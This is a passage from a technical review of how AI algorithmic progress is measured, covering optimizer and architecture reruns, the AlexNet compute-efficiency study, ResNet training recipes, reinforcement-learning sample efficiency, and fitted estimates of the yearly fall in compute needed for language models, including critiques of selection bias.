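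Wen and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to batch size, the amount of text processed before each update. Semenov and colleagues did most of their tuning with batches of about 16,000 to 131,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisier updates, which favors methods like MARS that smooth out noise. At larger scale the two teams used similar batches, but Wen and colleagues tried higher learning rates and tuned Muon's learning rate for token embeddings separately. This explanation comes from only one of the two teams, which calls it an initial investigation.

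The share of a claimed speedup that survives a rerun therefore depends on how the rerun is set up as well as on the original claim. SOAP's share is 0.78 in the table, but it would be about zero or negative under the conditions in which Semenov and colleagues found AdamW ahead.

### Newer transformer modifications

Zhao and colleagues repeated Narang and colleagues' comparison with 19 newer modifications, testing each against a standard transformer of 1.2 billion parameters. They gave every model the same data, settings and number of training steps, and measured average accuracy on 12 tests. Across three baseline runs with different random starting values, average accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points. Six modifications appeared to help, six appeared to hurt, and seven were too close to the baseline to tell apart.

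If 19 useless modifications are each tested at a 5% error rate, there is a 62% chance that at least one passes. After Zhao and colleagues corrected for this, only two improvements remained significant. Softpick, which sets small attention weights to exactly zero, raised accuracy by 0.9 points. HybridNorm, which changes where the network rescales its signals, raised it by 0.7 points. At 3 billion parameters, HybridNorm did not finish training in any of three attempts.

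However, the results at 3 billion parameters also show that a strict test can discard real gains. Zhao and colleagues retrained seven modifications that had scored above the baseline at the smaller size, two of them by margins within the noise. All seven beat the baseline again, by 0.9 to 1.7 points, and one of those two came first. But they ran the larger baseline only once, and an unlucky run would have inflated all seven leads. To account for the leads entirely, that run would have had to be much unluckier than the variation at the smaller size suggests is likely.

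Loss was a poor guide to accuracy for some designs. Replacing the standard attention calculation with a simpler function raised loss by only 2.4% but lowered accuracy by 16 points. A rerun that measures compute at equal loss could therefore show a compute saving that users would not see.

### Why a rerun can understate a gain

Outsiders may tune a new method less than its inventors did. *Muon in Vision Transformers* (2026) ran Muon with learning rates tuned for AdamW and describes its results as a lower bound on what Muon could do. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) found that limited tuning hurts Muon more than AdamW. With only one randomly chosen setting, Muon fell an expected 13.7% short of its best result on the validation measure, against 7.5% for AdamW. Zhao and colleagues did no separate tuning because they wanted a single protocol for every design, and they acknowledge that some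 failures might disappear with a different recipe.

A rerun may also test a different version of the method. Semenov and colleagues found that basic Muon did much worse than a version that applies weight decay to all parameters, so testing only the basic version would have made Muon look like a weak optimizer. Zhao and colleagues could reproduce only part of HyperConnections, a scheme with several parallel paths between layers, because their code did not support the rest.

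Scale is harder to deal with. The positive report on HyperConnections used a model with 671 billion parameters, more than 200 times the size of the largest model that Zhao and colleagues trained. If a gain appears only at that size, a small rerun will miss it. It is just as possible for a small rerun to find a gain that larger models don't show, as Muon's shrinking gain suggests.

The papers that get rerun are not a random sample. Wen and colleagues picked widely used and recent optimizers, and Zhao and colleagues required a published test on a model with at least 500 million parameters. Claims of 2× attract attention, and unusually large claims are more likely than modest ones to be inflated by errors. A typical claim may therefore keep a larger share of its speedup when rerun than the table suggests. The share could also be smaller, since methods already tested on models that large have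 passed some scrutiny.

### Muon as a gain that survived

Muon, an optimizer from a public contest to train a small language model quickly, updates each matrix of parameters as a whole instead of adjusting every parameter separately. Its claimed 2× speedup did not hold up, but several teams have found a smaller advantage. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, it beat AdamW in every main comparison where both used the same amount of data, on two language models and two image models. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) reports that, with tuned learning rates, Muon's pretraining loss was 0.03 to 0.20 lower than AdamW's on models with 60 million parameters.

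*When Does Muon Actually Win?* found that AdamW was ahead of Muon on language when measured by running time, because Muon's own calculations took up more than half of the training time. The tests used small models and unoptimized reference code on a single chip, so the overhead was far above the 10% that better implementations achieve.

Developers have also used Muon at large scale. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its large language model Kimi K2 with a variant of it. This seems to conflict with the prediction that Muon would already fall behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters. Either the extrapolation is wrong or Moonshot's variant and settings avoid the problem. However, adoption doesn't show how large the gain is, because a developer may switch for a saving of a few percent.

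*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason why Muon's advantage shrinks. Rescaling many of the weight matrices in a modern transformer barely changes its output, so a training step affects the output mainly by turning these matrices in new directions. A step of fixed size turns a matrix less when the matrix has a larger norm, and weight decay controls this only indirectly. The paper's method, Hyperball, holds the norm of each matrix and each update constant. With Hyperball, Muon's gain over AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters rose from about 1.1× to between 1.2× and 1.3×.

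These are the inventors' own figures, and they compare Muon with Hyperball against AdamW without it. In a separate test, Adam and Muon, each with Hyperball, both matched ordinary models about 10% larger, so the old optimizer would also get some of the gain. On a model with 8 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, but the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand.

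## Counting the compute needed to match an old model

Researchers can measure how fast the whole field improved, rather than how much compute one idea saved, by counting the compute that newer models need to match an old one. The earliest estimates of this kind for neural networks date from 2020 to 2022 and cover image recognition and game playing. Forecasters now rely more on trend studies of language models and on the falling cost of reproducing GPT-2, a 2019 language model. But the early studies already had the same problem with baselines.

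### The 44-fold fall since AlexNet

AlexNet is a 2012 neural network whose results on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, set off the wave of interest in neural networks. Hernandez and Brown trained a copy of AlexNet and used its top-5 accuracy as their target. The copy scored 79.1%, meaning that the correct label was among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the test images. They then trained 14 later networks from open-source code and recorded how many passes through the 1.28 million training images each one needed to match that score.

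Training compute is the number of operations per image times the number of images times the number of passes. AlexNet took 90 passes at 0.77 billion operations per image, or 69.3 billion operations for each image in the training set. EfficientNet-B0, a 2019 network, took 4 passes at 0.39 billion, or 1.56 billion, so AlexNet used about 44 times as much compute. The table lists the networks that held the record for least compute.

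| Network | Year | Passes to match AlexNet | Billion operations per image | Fall in compute since AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1× |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3× |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 11× |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 25× |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 44× |

A 44-fold fall over seven years means the compute needed halved about every 16 months. Networks that never held the record for least compute don't affect the estimate. VGG-11, for example, needed 38% more compute than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy, although its final accuracy was higher.

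Hernandez and Brown did little tuning. They used the settings suggested with the open-source code and checked them with a small search on one network, ResNet-18. Their one important change was to lower the learning rate smoothly instead of in sudden steps for every network except AlexNet. Before the change, many networks reached AlexNet's accuracy on exactly the 31st pass through the training data, just after the first sudden drop in learning rate. The smooth schedule often cut the compute these networks needed by a factor of 2 to 4. AlexNet would probably have gained less, because it had to reach its own final accuracy, while the newer networks only had to pass that level on the way to a higher one.

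EfficientNet's inventors supplied the figure for their own network, from a run with a shorter warm-up than usual. With so few passes, a small difference changes the result a lot. If EfficientNet had needed 5 passes instead of 4, the compute required would have fallen 36-fold.

### How an undertrained AlexNet inflates the figure

Hernandez and Brown trained AlexNet with the schedule from its 2012 paper, which cuts the learning rate to a tenth every 30 passes. After 62 of the 90 passes, the network had reached 78.8%, 0.3 points below its final score. They calculate that if the original researchers had stopped there, the fall in compute would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. A schedule designed for a shorter run might have saved more compute. If careful tuning could have brought AlexNet to 79.1% in 30 passes, the fall would be 15-fold.

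Poor training of the old model can also lower the target. AlexNet's inventors reported a top-5 accuracy of 83.0%, almost four points above the copy. Some of the gap may come from testing, since Hernandez and Brown scored a single central crop of each image and not all of the original papers did. If the rest came from a worse training run, the newer networks would have needed more passes to match a properly trained AlexNet.

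Hernandez and Brown argue that the 44-fold figure is more likely too low than too high. AlexNet's inventors had tuned their network for the accuracy it reached, while the later networks were built for much higher accuracies and nobody had optimized them to reach 79.1% quickly. The copy of AlexNet also started from better initial parameter values than the original, which made the old network look stronger than it was in 2012. The method also leaves out the progress that AlexNet itself represented, because no earlier system could match it with a feasible amount of compute.

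The starting point had a larger effect in DawnBench, a contest to train networks cheaply. Hernandez and Brown report that entrants cut the cost of reaching a fixed ImageNet accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year, a 184-fold fall. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, points out that another initial entry cost only $1,113, which makes the fall 88-fold. Part of the fall in cost came from cheaper computing rather than better algorithms.

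Hernandez and Brown calculated progress in machine translation without rerunning the old model. They divided an estimate of the compute used to train a 2014 translation network, 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, by the compute a transformer had used to reach the same score three years later, and found a 61-fold reduction. Any waste in the original run therefore counts as progress. The same applies to their figure for OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2. OpenAI retrained it to the same skill with a fifth of the compute two months after the original, but the first run had taken ten months, during which the game kept changing.

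### Old image networks with modern recipes

ResNet-50, a 2015 image network, remained a common baseline for new designs for years. Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, kept the design and changed only how they trained it. Their recipes blend pairs of training images or paste part of one image into another, lower the learning rate smoothly, and use a newer optimizer and a different loss function. Accuracy is top-1, the share of images for which the network's first guess is correct. The last column is calculated from the number of passes and the number of pixels per image.

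| Recipe for ResNet-50 | Passes | Width of training images | Top-1 accuracy | Compute relative to the 2015 recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | 90 | 224 pixels | 75.3% | 1 |
| PyTorch software library | 90 | 224 | 76.1% | 1 |
| New, short | 100 | 160 | 78.1% | about 0.6 |
| New, medium | 300 | 224 | 79.8% | 3.3 |
| New, long | 600 | 224 | 80.4% | 6.7 |

The short recipe beat the 2015 result by 2.8 points with about 40% less compute. Luck can't explain the accuracy gain, because accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points across 100 runs of the medium recipe with different random starting values.

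The choice of recipe also changes how much progress later designs seem to have made. Before the retraining, EfficientNet-B0 scored 77.1% and ResNet-50 scored 76.1%, with EfficientNet-B0 using a tenth of the operations per image. When Wightman and colleagues trained both families with the long recipe, ResNet-50 reached 80.4%. EfficientNet-B2 matched it with about a quarter of the operations, so the newer design's advantage fell from about 10× to about 4×. The recipe favored ResNet-50 because Wightman and colleagues tuned it for that network and did not adapt it to the others. On the graphics chip they tested, ResNet-50 also processed images about 40% faster than B2 despite using more operations. *Revisiting ResNets* (2021) also reports that ResNets with better training and scaling outperformed EfficientNets at all scales.

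Training two networks with the same recipe doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Wightman and colleagues tuned one recipe for ResNet-50 and another for DeiT-S, a transformer of about the same size. Both recipes used the same number of passes over the training data. ResNet-50 was more accurate with the first recipe (79.9% to 79.6%), and DeiT-S was more accurate with the second (80.4% to 79.2%).

### Whether a better recipe counts as progress

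The baseline for measuring the total fall in compute should be AlexNet trained as well as anyone could have trained it in 2012. If training methods invented later let AlexNet reach 79.1% with a third of the compute, that saving would count as progress. Researchers could already have cut the run to 62 passes through the data in 2012, so the 44-fold figure drops to 30-fold. The baseline should also exclude the better initial values used in the copy of AlexNet, and excluding them would push the figure back up.

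Measuring how much newer network designs contributed, however, requires training both networks with the best modern recipe. Otherwise, the threefold saving from the recipe is wrongly credited to design. The 44-fold fall would then split into about 15× from the designs and 3× from the recipe. Hernandez and Brown credit the fall almost entirely to design, including ways of skipping unneeded connections, better scaling, and automated search for network layouts. They say they relied mainly on indirect evidence and the original researchers' explanations, with few ablations, so the credit they give to design is more doubtful than the total.

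New methods and neglected tuning are not always easy to tell apart. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, rebuilt a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits. The original data no longer existed, so he used digits from a later collection. His copy made 82 errors on 2,007 test digits, against 102 in the 1989 paper. He then updated the recipe in stages:

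- A modern loss function and the AdamW optimizer cut the errors to 72.
- Shifting the training images by up to one pixel, with 60 passes instead of 23, cut them to 43.
- Dropout and a simpler activation function, with 80 passes, cut them to 32.

The error rate fell by about 60%, and more than half of that drop came at the stage that added shifted images. A researcher in 1989 could have tried shifting images by a pixel, since it needs no later mathematics. But the full recipe would have lengthened the original training run from 3 days to almost 12, so the technique was practical mainly because computers had improved. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) cites the exercise as evidence of better algorithms and wrongly describes it as needing no additional compute. However, Karpathy found that extra passes alone barely helped the original recipe.

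### Fitting a trend to published image networks

Erdil and Besiroglu objected to measuring progress against a fixed accuracy target. An easy target understates progress, because an old network would soon reach it if made larger. A hard target can make progress look almost unlimited, because an old network might need an enormous amount of compute to reach it. In their fitted model, the compute needed for 60% top-1 accuracy halves every 7.7 months, and the compute needed for 84% halves every 5.4 months. For 88%, slightly above the best recent networks they mention, it halves every 0.67 months, which would mean a fall of roughly 250,000-fold a year. Hernandez and Brown had checked a second target, ResNet-50's accuracy, and found almost the same halving time as for AlexNet's (17 months against 16), but two targets are too few to show whether the choice of target matters.

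To avoid choosing a target accuracy, Erdil and Besiroglu collected 124 image networks with their published accuracy, training data and estimated training compute. They fitted a formula in which accuracy depends on effective compute and effective data, which can grow with the year as well as with the amounts actually used. In their main fit, being a year newer improved a network's accuracy as much as multiplying its compute by about 2.8. Refitting the formula to resampled data gave an average halving time of nine months for the compute needed, or a reduction of about 2.5 times a year. That is also the default rate in Epoch AI's older forecasting tool.

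Erdil and Besiroglu excluded reruns of earlier networks because they considered the reported scores unreliable, so a later paper's poorly trained baseline can't enter this data. Each network counts at the accuracy its inventors reported, which for ResNet-50 excludes the 80.4% it reached with a 2021 training recipe. Better training recipes therefore count as progress, which suits an estimate of total algorithmic progress. The remaining risk is that inventors tuned their networks less in 2012 than in 2021 for reasons unrelated to better methods.

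Erdil and Besiroglu's estimated rate of progress is almost twice the one from AlexNet, and they give two reasons for the difference. One is that AlexNet's performance is an easy target. The other is that Hernandez and Brown's reruns of old networks benefited from faster modern software. This is less convincing, because faster software performs the same operations in less time, which doesn't change the operation count. In any case, Erdil and Besiroglu's 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 25 months, which includes the AlexNet estimate of 16 months. They also warn that they have too little data to show whether the rate was constant.

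### Sample efficiency in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, and each step it takes in a game or simulation is a sample. Dorner used published training curves to find how many samples the best algorithm of each date needed to reach a fixed score. The number halved every 10 to 18 months on 57 Atari games. On simulated robots, it halved every 5 to 24 months when the program was given the robots' exact positions, and every 4 to 9 months when the program was given only images. Ho and colleagues summarize the results as 5 to 18 months, but Dorner's full range is 4 to 24 months.

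This data includes weak baselines. For the Atari games, Dorner took the curves for several early algorithms, including the 2015 starting point, DQN, from the paper that introduced a later rival, Rainbow. For the simulated robots, the curves for an algorithm called DDPG came from the paper on its successor, TD3. That paper included a better-tuned DDPG, but Dorner used the version with the original settings. The data also includes a tuned DDPG from another paper, dated to that paper's publication, so better tuning of an old algorithm counts as progress in the year it was published.

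Dorner fitted the trend to the record at each date, so a badly run old algorithm affects the trend only if it sets a record, which is most likely at the start. DQN set the first Atari record, and its published training curve fell further short of its reported final performance than most others did. Dorner says this may have inflated the apparent progress.

Tuning can greatly improve sample efficiency. Retuning Rainbow for training with little data cut the samples it needed by a factor of more than 10, mainly by updating the network more often for each sample. At the rate Dorner measured starting from DQN, a doubling of sample efficiency every 11 months, that equals about three years of progress without a new algorithm. However, one such retuning used 32 times as much compute per sample. Dorner argues that the distortion is probably limited, because if early researchers had wasted far more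 samples than later ones, the early results would sit systematically above the trend line, and they don't. Dorner could not check this directly, since the study retuned none of the algorithms.

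## Estimating a yearly rate from published language models

The standard estimate of the yearly rate for language models comes from published scores rather than from rerunning the models. Ho and colleagues collected the scores, sizes and dates of several hundred models and fitted an equation to them, much as Erdil and Besiroglu had done for image networks. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given score halves about every eight months, or falls 2.83-fold each year.

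### The equation

Every model in the data has a perplexity score on Penn Treebank or on one of two collections of Wikipedia articles, WikiText-2 and WikiText-103. The models date from 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues started from the scaling formula given earlier, in which loss falls as the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D grow. They then let each term shrink steadily with the calendar year Y:

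L = (A / N^α) × e^(−p(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) × e^(−q(Y − Y₀))

Y₀ is a fixed reference year, and p and q are the yearly rates at which the two terms shrink when N and D stay the same. A and B differ between the three test texts, but the other constants are the same for all of them. The main version leaves out E, the loss that no model can remove, because the data are too noisy to estimate it.

A model published a year later needs e^(q/β) times less data to reach the same data term, and e^(p/α) times fewer parameters to reach the same parameter term. Training compute is about 6ND, so the two reductions multiply. The published estimates are p = 0.004, α = 0.068, q = 0.036 and β = 0.040. The compute needed therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.06 + 0.90), or about 2.6, each year, so it halves every 8.7 months. When Ho and colleagues refitted the equation to resampled data, they got a median halving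 time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

Nearly all of the saving seems to come from better use of data, but the evidence for that split is weak. The combined rate is reasonably stable, but in the refits improvement often moved from one term to the other, and neither p nor q differs significantly from zero.

### Which models the estimate includes

Ho and colleagues found about 410 models in 226 papers and scored 25 models themselves. They could use only 231, because the equation needs a score, a date, a parameter count and a dataset size for each model. They took at most three models from any paper.

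If a paper reported several models, the researchers included one only if it used different data, had a very different size or used a significantly different algorithm. When a paper had ten or more models, they preferred the models with the lowest perplexity. They left out minor variations and ablations that did not change the number of parameters. They also left out models that look up stored text, compressed models, networks designed by automated search, distilled models, and models with a cache of recent words.

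These rules allow reruns of older methods, which Erdil and Besiroglu excluded. If a paper introduced a transformer and reran an LSTM for comparison, both could qualify, since they use different algorithms. The preference for the best scores and the limit of three per paper should keep many reruns out. Any that remain would normally carry the date of the later paper. A badly tuned LSTM dated 2019 makes the models of 2019 look worse, so it lowers the estimated rate of progress.

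As with the image networks, a larger concern is that inventors' tuning of their own models may have improved over the years. Ho and colleagues calculate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%. Three years at that rate would lower it by 27%, almost the same as the 28% drop for the LSTM with 10 million parameters between 2014 and 2017. That LSTM improved partly because of new kinds of dropout and partly because of thousands of tuning runs that earlier researchers had not made, and an equation that contains only the date can't separate the two.

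### Changes in how researchers score models

Perplexity also depends on how researchers prepare and score the test text. Ho and colleagues list several such effects. The last column of the table gives each one in years of progress at 10% a year.

| Change | Effect on perplexity | Equivalent years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the pretraining data (one model with 1.3 billion parameters) | 8.27 to 5.59 | 3.7 |
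| Splitting words into smaller pieces (one LSTM) | about 30% lower | 3.4 |
| Undoing formatting quirks in WikiText-103 | about 10% lower | 1 |
| Scoring the text in longer steps to save compute, which gives the model less context | about 10% higher | −0.9 |

They excluded non-standard evaluations where they could identify them, but many papers did not describe their procedure in enough detail to check. They also mention runtime adaptation, in which a model keeps adjusting to the test text during scoring. This sometimes has as large an effect as the formatting fix. They expect most of these differences to act as noise and argue that a 10% improvement every year is too large for changes in scoring to explain.

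That argument works better for small yearly changes than for a single large one. A 30% reduction that benefited every later model and no earlier one would account for about a third of the measured progress over nine or ten years. But most models tested on the same text have similar vocabularies. When Ho and colleagues added vocabulary size to the equation, the median halving time was still 8.0 months.

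Context length, the amount of preceding text a model can use, is harder to dismiss. By a rough calculation, the yearly reduction in loss from longer contexts could have been 10% to 60% as large as the reduction from algorithmic progress. Whether to subtract this effect depends on how algorithmic progress is defined, since developers needed better algorithms to make long contexts practical.

### The interval and the 22,000-fold figure

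Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation and repeated the estimate under several different assumptions.

| Version | Median halving time (months) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | 8.4 | 4.5 to 14.3 |
| Ten versions that predicted held-out models best, combined | 7.8 | 1.5 to 17.6 |
| With an irreducible loss | 8.8 | 4.2 to 18.7 |
| Allowing for similarity between models from one paper | 8.1 | 2.9 to 13.8 |
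| Counting repeated passes over the data, dropping models where the number is unknown | 3.5 | 1.4 to 20.9 |
| Counting repeated passes, assuming one where the number is unknown | 9.1 | 4.8 to 16.9 |

Most of the medians are close together, but all of these versions use the same public results, and none accounts for differences in skill between developers in the same year. Their agreement therefore does little to rule out shared errors.

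The published interval for the halving time also depends on the version of the paper. The preprint gives a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months, while the abstract of the conference version by Ho and colleagues gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. A later table in Epoch AI's newsletter, recalculated with updated data, lists the estimate as 3× a year with a 95% interval of 1.5× to 64×. These limits correspond to halving times of about 22 and 2 months, so the newsletter gives as a 95% interval the same range that the abstract gives as a 90% interval. Using the preprint's interval assumes much more precision than the later versions support.

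The study's best-known figure is a 22,000-fold gain from better pretraining algorithms between 2014 and 2023. At 2.83× a year, a gain that large takes 9.6 years, which fits that period. The period starts with the earliest model whose training compute is known. The full dataset starts in 2012, and eleven years at the same rate would give about 93,000×.

The figure is an extrapolation. Ho and colleagues say they don't observe a gain of even 10,000× anywhere in their data. Over the same 9.6 years, a halving time of 14 months would give a gain of about 300×, and one of 5 months about 9 million×. Gundlach and colleagues later tried to explain the figure with controlled experiments.

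### Estimates from newer benchmarks

Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, which makes a long trend hard to measure. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability passes the benchmark's difficulty. They then related capability C to training compute F:

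C = k ln F + b

Here k measures how much capability a developer gains from more compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within a family, because models in a family share a training recipe. They had enough data for three families from Meta (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1), with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6×, a year.

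The estimated rate is very sensitive to k. It is 4× a year with the LLaMA 2 value of 0.20 and 20× a year with the LLaMA 3.1 value of 0.12. Ho, Denain and colleagues found the LLaMA 3.1 value suspicious but had no strong reason to exclude it. They also tried other methods.

| Method | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Main method | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Main method, distilled models included | about 5× | not given |
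| Main method, but following the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones | 9× | 3× to 40× |
| k estimated from all models instead of families | 2.7× | 1.1× to 6.5× |
| One regression on compute and date together | 20× | 7× to 40× |
| Lines through the cheapest models at each capability level | 10× (median) | 2× to 400× |

Estimating k from all models makes the rate too low. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so some of the gain from algorithms looks like a gain from compute. The single regression in the table cannot reliably separate the two for the same reason. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) also used a statistical model to estimate the rate, and found 3× a year, with an interval of 2× to 40×.

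### Lines through the cheapest models

A simpler method needs no equation relating capability to compute. Researchers choose a capability level and list, in order of release, the models that reached it. They keep the first model and each later one that used less compute than any before it, then fit a line to the compute of these models against their release dates. The slope is the yearly fall in compute at that level.

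Aaron Scher of MIRI used this method to estimate catch-up progress. He took compute estimates from Epoch AI and capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. He drew a line for each score from 5 to 60 in steps of five. The median slope was 16× a year, and an average with weights he chose was about 60×. After considering other evidence, he expected catch-up progress of about 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

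No line passes through more than eight models, and three pass through only two. The slopes range from 2× a year at a score of 50 to 30,000× at a score of 45. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach 45. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with roughly a tenth of the compute. Scher notes that nobody made a tenfold algorithmic improvement in that week. Without Grok 3, the slope at 45 is still about 3,000× a year.

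Ho, Denain and colleagues give a more extreme example. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If the compute needed for a given performance fell fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. Extrapolating from these two models treats a difference between the developers' methods and budgets as a yearly trend.

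Missing models cause a similar error at low scores. GPT-4, which scored 21.5 on the index, is the first model in Scher's data to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20, because weaker models lack either a score or a compute estimate. The starting compute for a score of 5 is therefore that of a model that scored four times as high. Errors in the compute estimates also matter, because the method selects the lowest estimates. Two wrong estimates in the database raised an early version of Scher's result to about 200× a year.

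Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, suggested that the result depended on Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, whose developers, he said, had used large amounts of compute to make up for poor efficiency. When Scher removed both models, the weighted average fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. Shah withdrew the claim but still considered the method unreliable, because its results varied widely with choices that should not matter much. But he agreed that 3× a year is too low for catch-up progress.

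### Differences between developers

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raises a more basic objection to the 2024 estimate. In the equation, algorithms improve only with the date, so it assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good algorithms.

Suppose two developers publish models with the same loss in the same year. One prepares its data well and needs 10 billion tokens, while the other needs 100 billion. A fit that includes only the date and the amount of data will underestimate the value of data, because these models reached the same loss with a tenfold difference in data. Since datasets grew over the years, the fit will then attribute some of the benefit of more data to the date, and the estimated rate of progress will be too high. If the developers who prepared their data better had instead used more of it,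 the estimated rate would be too low.

Whitfill derives the size of the error for a simplified case in which only the data term matters. Let θ be the true yearly rate (q/β in the equation above) and d the yearly growth in the logarithm of dataset size. Let V be the variance in the logarithm of dataset size that the date does not explain. Finally, let c be the covariance between that logarithm and a developer's hidden advantage over others at the same date. With enough models, the estimated rate is:

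θ − (θ + d) × c / (V + c)

The estimate is too high when c is negative and too low when c is positive. The sign of c is unclear from economic reasoning. It could be positive because the largest companies may have both the most data and the best methods, or negative because a developer with better methods may need less data to stay ahead.

Whitfill tested the formula on simulated results, using the real dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study. He set the true rate at 45% a year, about half of what Ho and colleagues had found for data. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between dataset size and hidden advantage was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These are continuous growth rates, so a true improvement of 1.57× a year appears as either 1.18× or 2.53×. Whitfill warns against taking the exact numbers seriously, because they depend on his assumption about how much developers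 differ.

He also tentatively estimates the actual error. β is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the algorithm fixed, but about 0.04 in the 2024 fit. Since the exponential growth rate is q/β, a β nine times too small would overstate that rate about ninefold. With the larger β, the 2.83× a year would become 1.12×, and the 22,000-fold gain would shrink to about 3×.

But the experimental exponent describes how quickly the removable part of the loss falls, while the exponent in the main 2024 fit applies to the total loss, because that fit has no irreducible loss. By the formula given earlier for language models, doubling compute at a loss of 2.5 lowers the removable part by about 10% and the total by about 3.3%. In the 2024 fit, doubling compute lowers the total by about 3.4%. The two estimates of the total nearly agree at that loss, although the formula implies larger gains from compute at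 the higher losses of early models. Ho and colleagues tested a version with an irreducible loss, but the estimated irreducible loss was zero for WikiText-103, so the test could not show how much leaving it out matters.

Whitfill's formula also rules out selection as the only cause of the gap. If selection were the only cause, the true rate could be positive only if datasets had grown by less than about 12% a year, but his two simulated results imply that they grew roughly 2.6-fold a year. The ninefold correction is therefore much too large. The objection is still valid, because nobody knows whether c is positive or negative, and a moderate correlation is enough to double the estimated rate or cut it by more than half.

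Tuning quality is one of the hidden differences between models that can bias the 2024 estimate. Poor tuning makes the estimate too low if small research groups tuned their models worst and also used the least data, and too high if wealthy developers wasted compute on poorly tuned runs.

### Ho's reply and best guess

Anson Ho, first author of both studies, replied in Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter. He accepted that it is "clearly false" to assume all developers have equally good software, and called the objection potentially devastating. Whitfill had also found a bug in the 2024 code, but fixing it barely changed the numbers.

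Ho's best guess is nonetheless that software progress runs at about 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. The figure includes better data and improvements made after pretraining, so it covers more than the 2024 estimate did. He gives several reasons for expecting a rate of several times a year:

- Different methods all allow for rapid progress.
- The rate is consistent with estimates for image recognition and with statements from developers.
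- OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with the same training compute. That implies a gain of 2× to 5× a year.

The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks because they draw on many of the same public models and compute estimates. Ho acknowledges that they share most of their weaknesses. He also finds a gain of 10× a year hard to explain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, and six years at that rate would be a millionfold gain, but the designs of the two models don't seem different enough to produce it. He thinks that better data and gains that grow with scale both contributed, but he isn't sure that they explain the rest.

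### Where weak baselines enter these estimates

A weak baseline within a paper mostly doesn't affect these estimates. The 2024 equation uses a model's own loss, size, data and date, and the newer estimates use its capability score, compute and date. If researchers claim that their transformer beats an LSTM fivefold, the calculation doesn't use that figure.

The exception is Ho and colleagues' estimate of what one idea, the transformer, contributed. They calculated that it saves about 7× in compute over other designs, with an interval from 3× to 46×, by comparing 103 transformers with 127 other models. If researchers tuned the other models less than the transformers, the estimate overstates the transformer's gain.

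Badly trained early models inflate the estimated yearly rate, but only slightly over a long period. If the first models used twice the compute they needed and the last used only what they needed, correcting for this over 9.6 years lowers the 2024 estimate from 2.83× to 2.63× a year. The estimate would fall to 2× only if the first models had used 28 times the compute they needed.

The same twofold waste distorts the yearly rate far more when the data cover only a few months. Scher's line for a score of 40 covers less than eight months, during which compute fell about sixfold, a rate of 16.5× a year. If the first model used twice the compute it needed, the real fall was about threefold, a rate of about 5.6× a year.

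Tuning models to benchmarks can inflate the newer estimates too. Ho, Denain and colleagues compared models' capability on benchmarks that leading developers had reported with their capability on benchmarks the developers had not reported. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, which under the main method is equivalent to about a doubling of compute. The difference was not statistically significant, and it would distort the rate only if it had grown over time. Scher's index also includes recent tests of tasks that nobody was training models for two years earlier. Old models look weaker on those tests, so they make a poor baseline, and matching them looks like a smaller achievement than it was.

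His scores for reasoning models also come from their highest effort setting, where a model generates far more text before answering. He compares two Alibaba models released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, beat Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute, but it cost more to run because it used many more tokens per answer. Some of the apparent saving in training compute had therefore shifted to running the model.

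### Distillation

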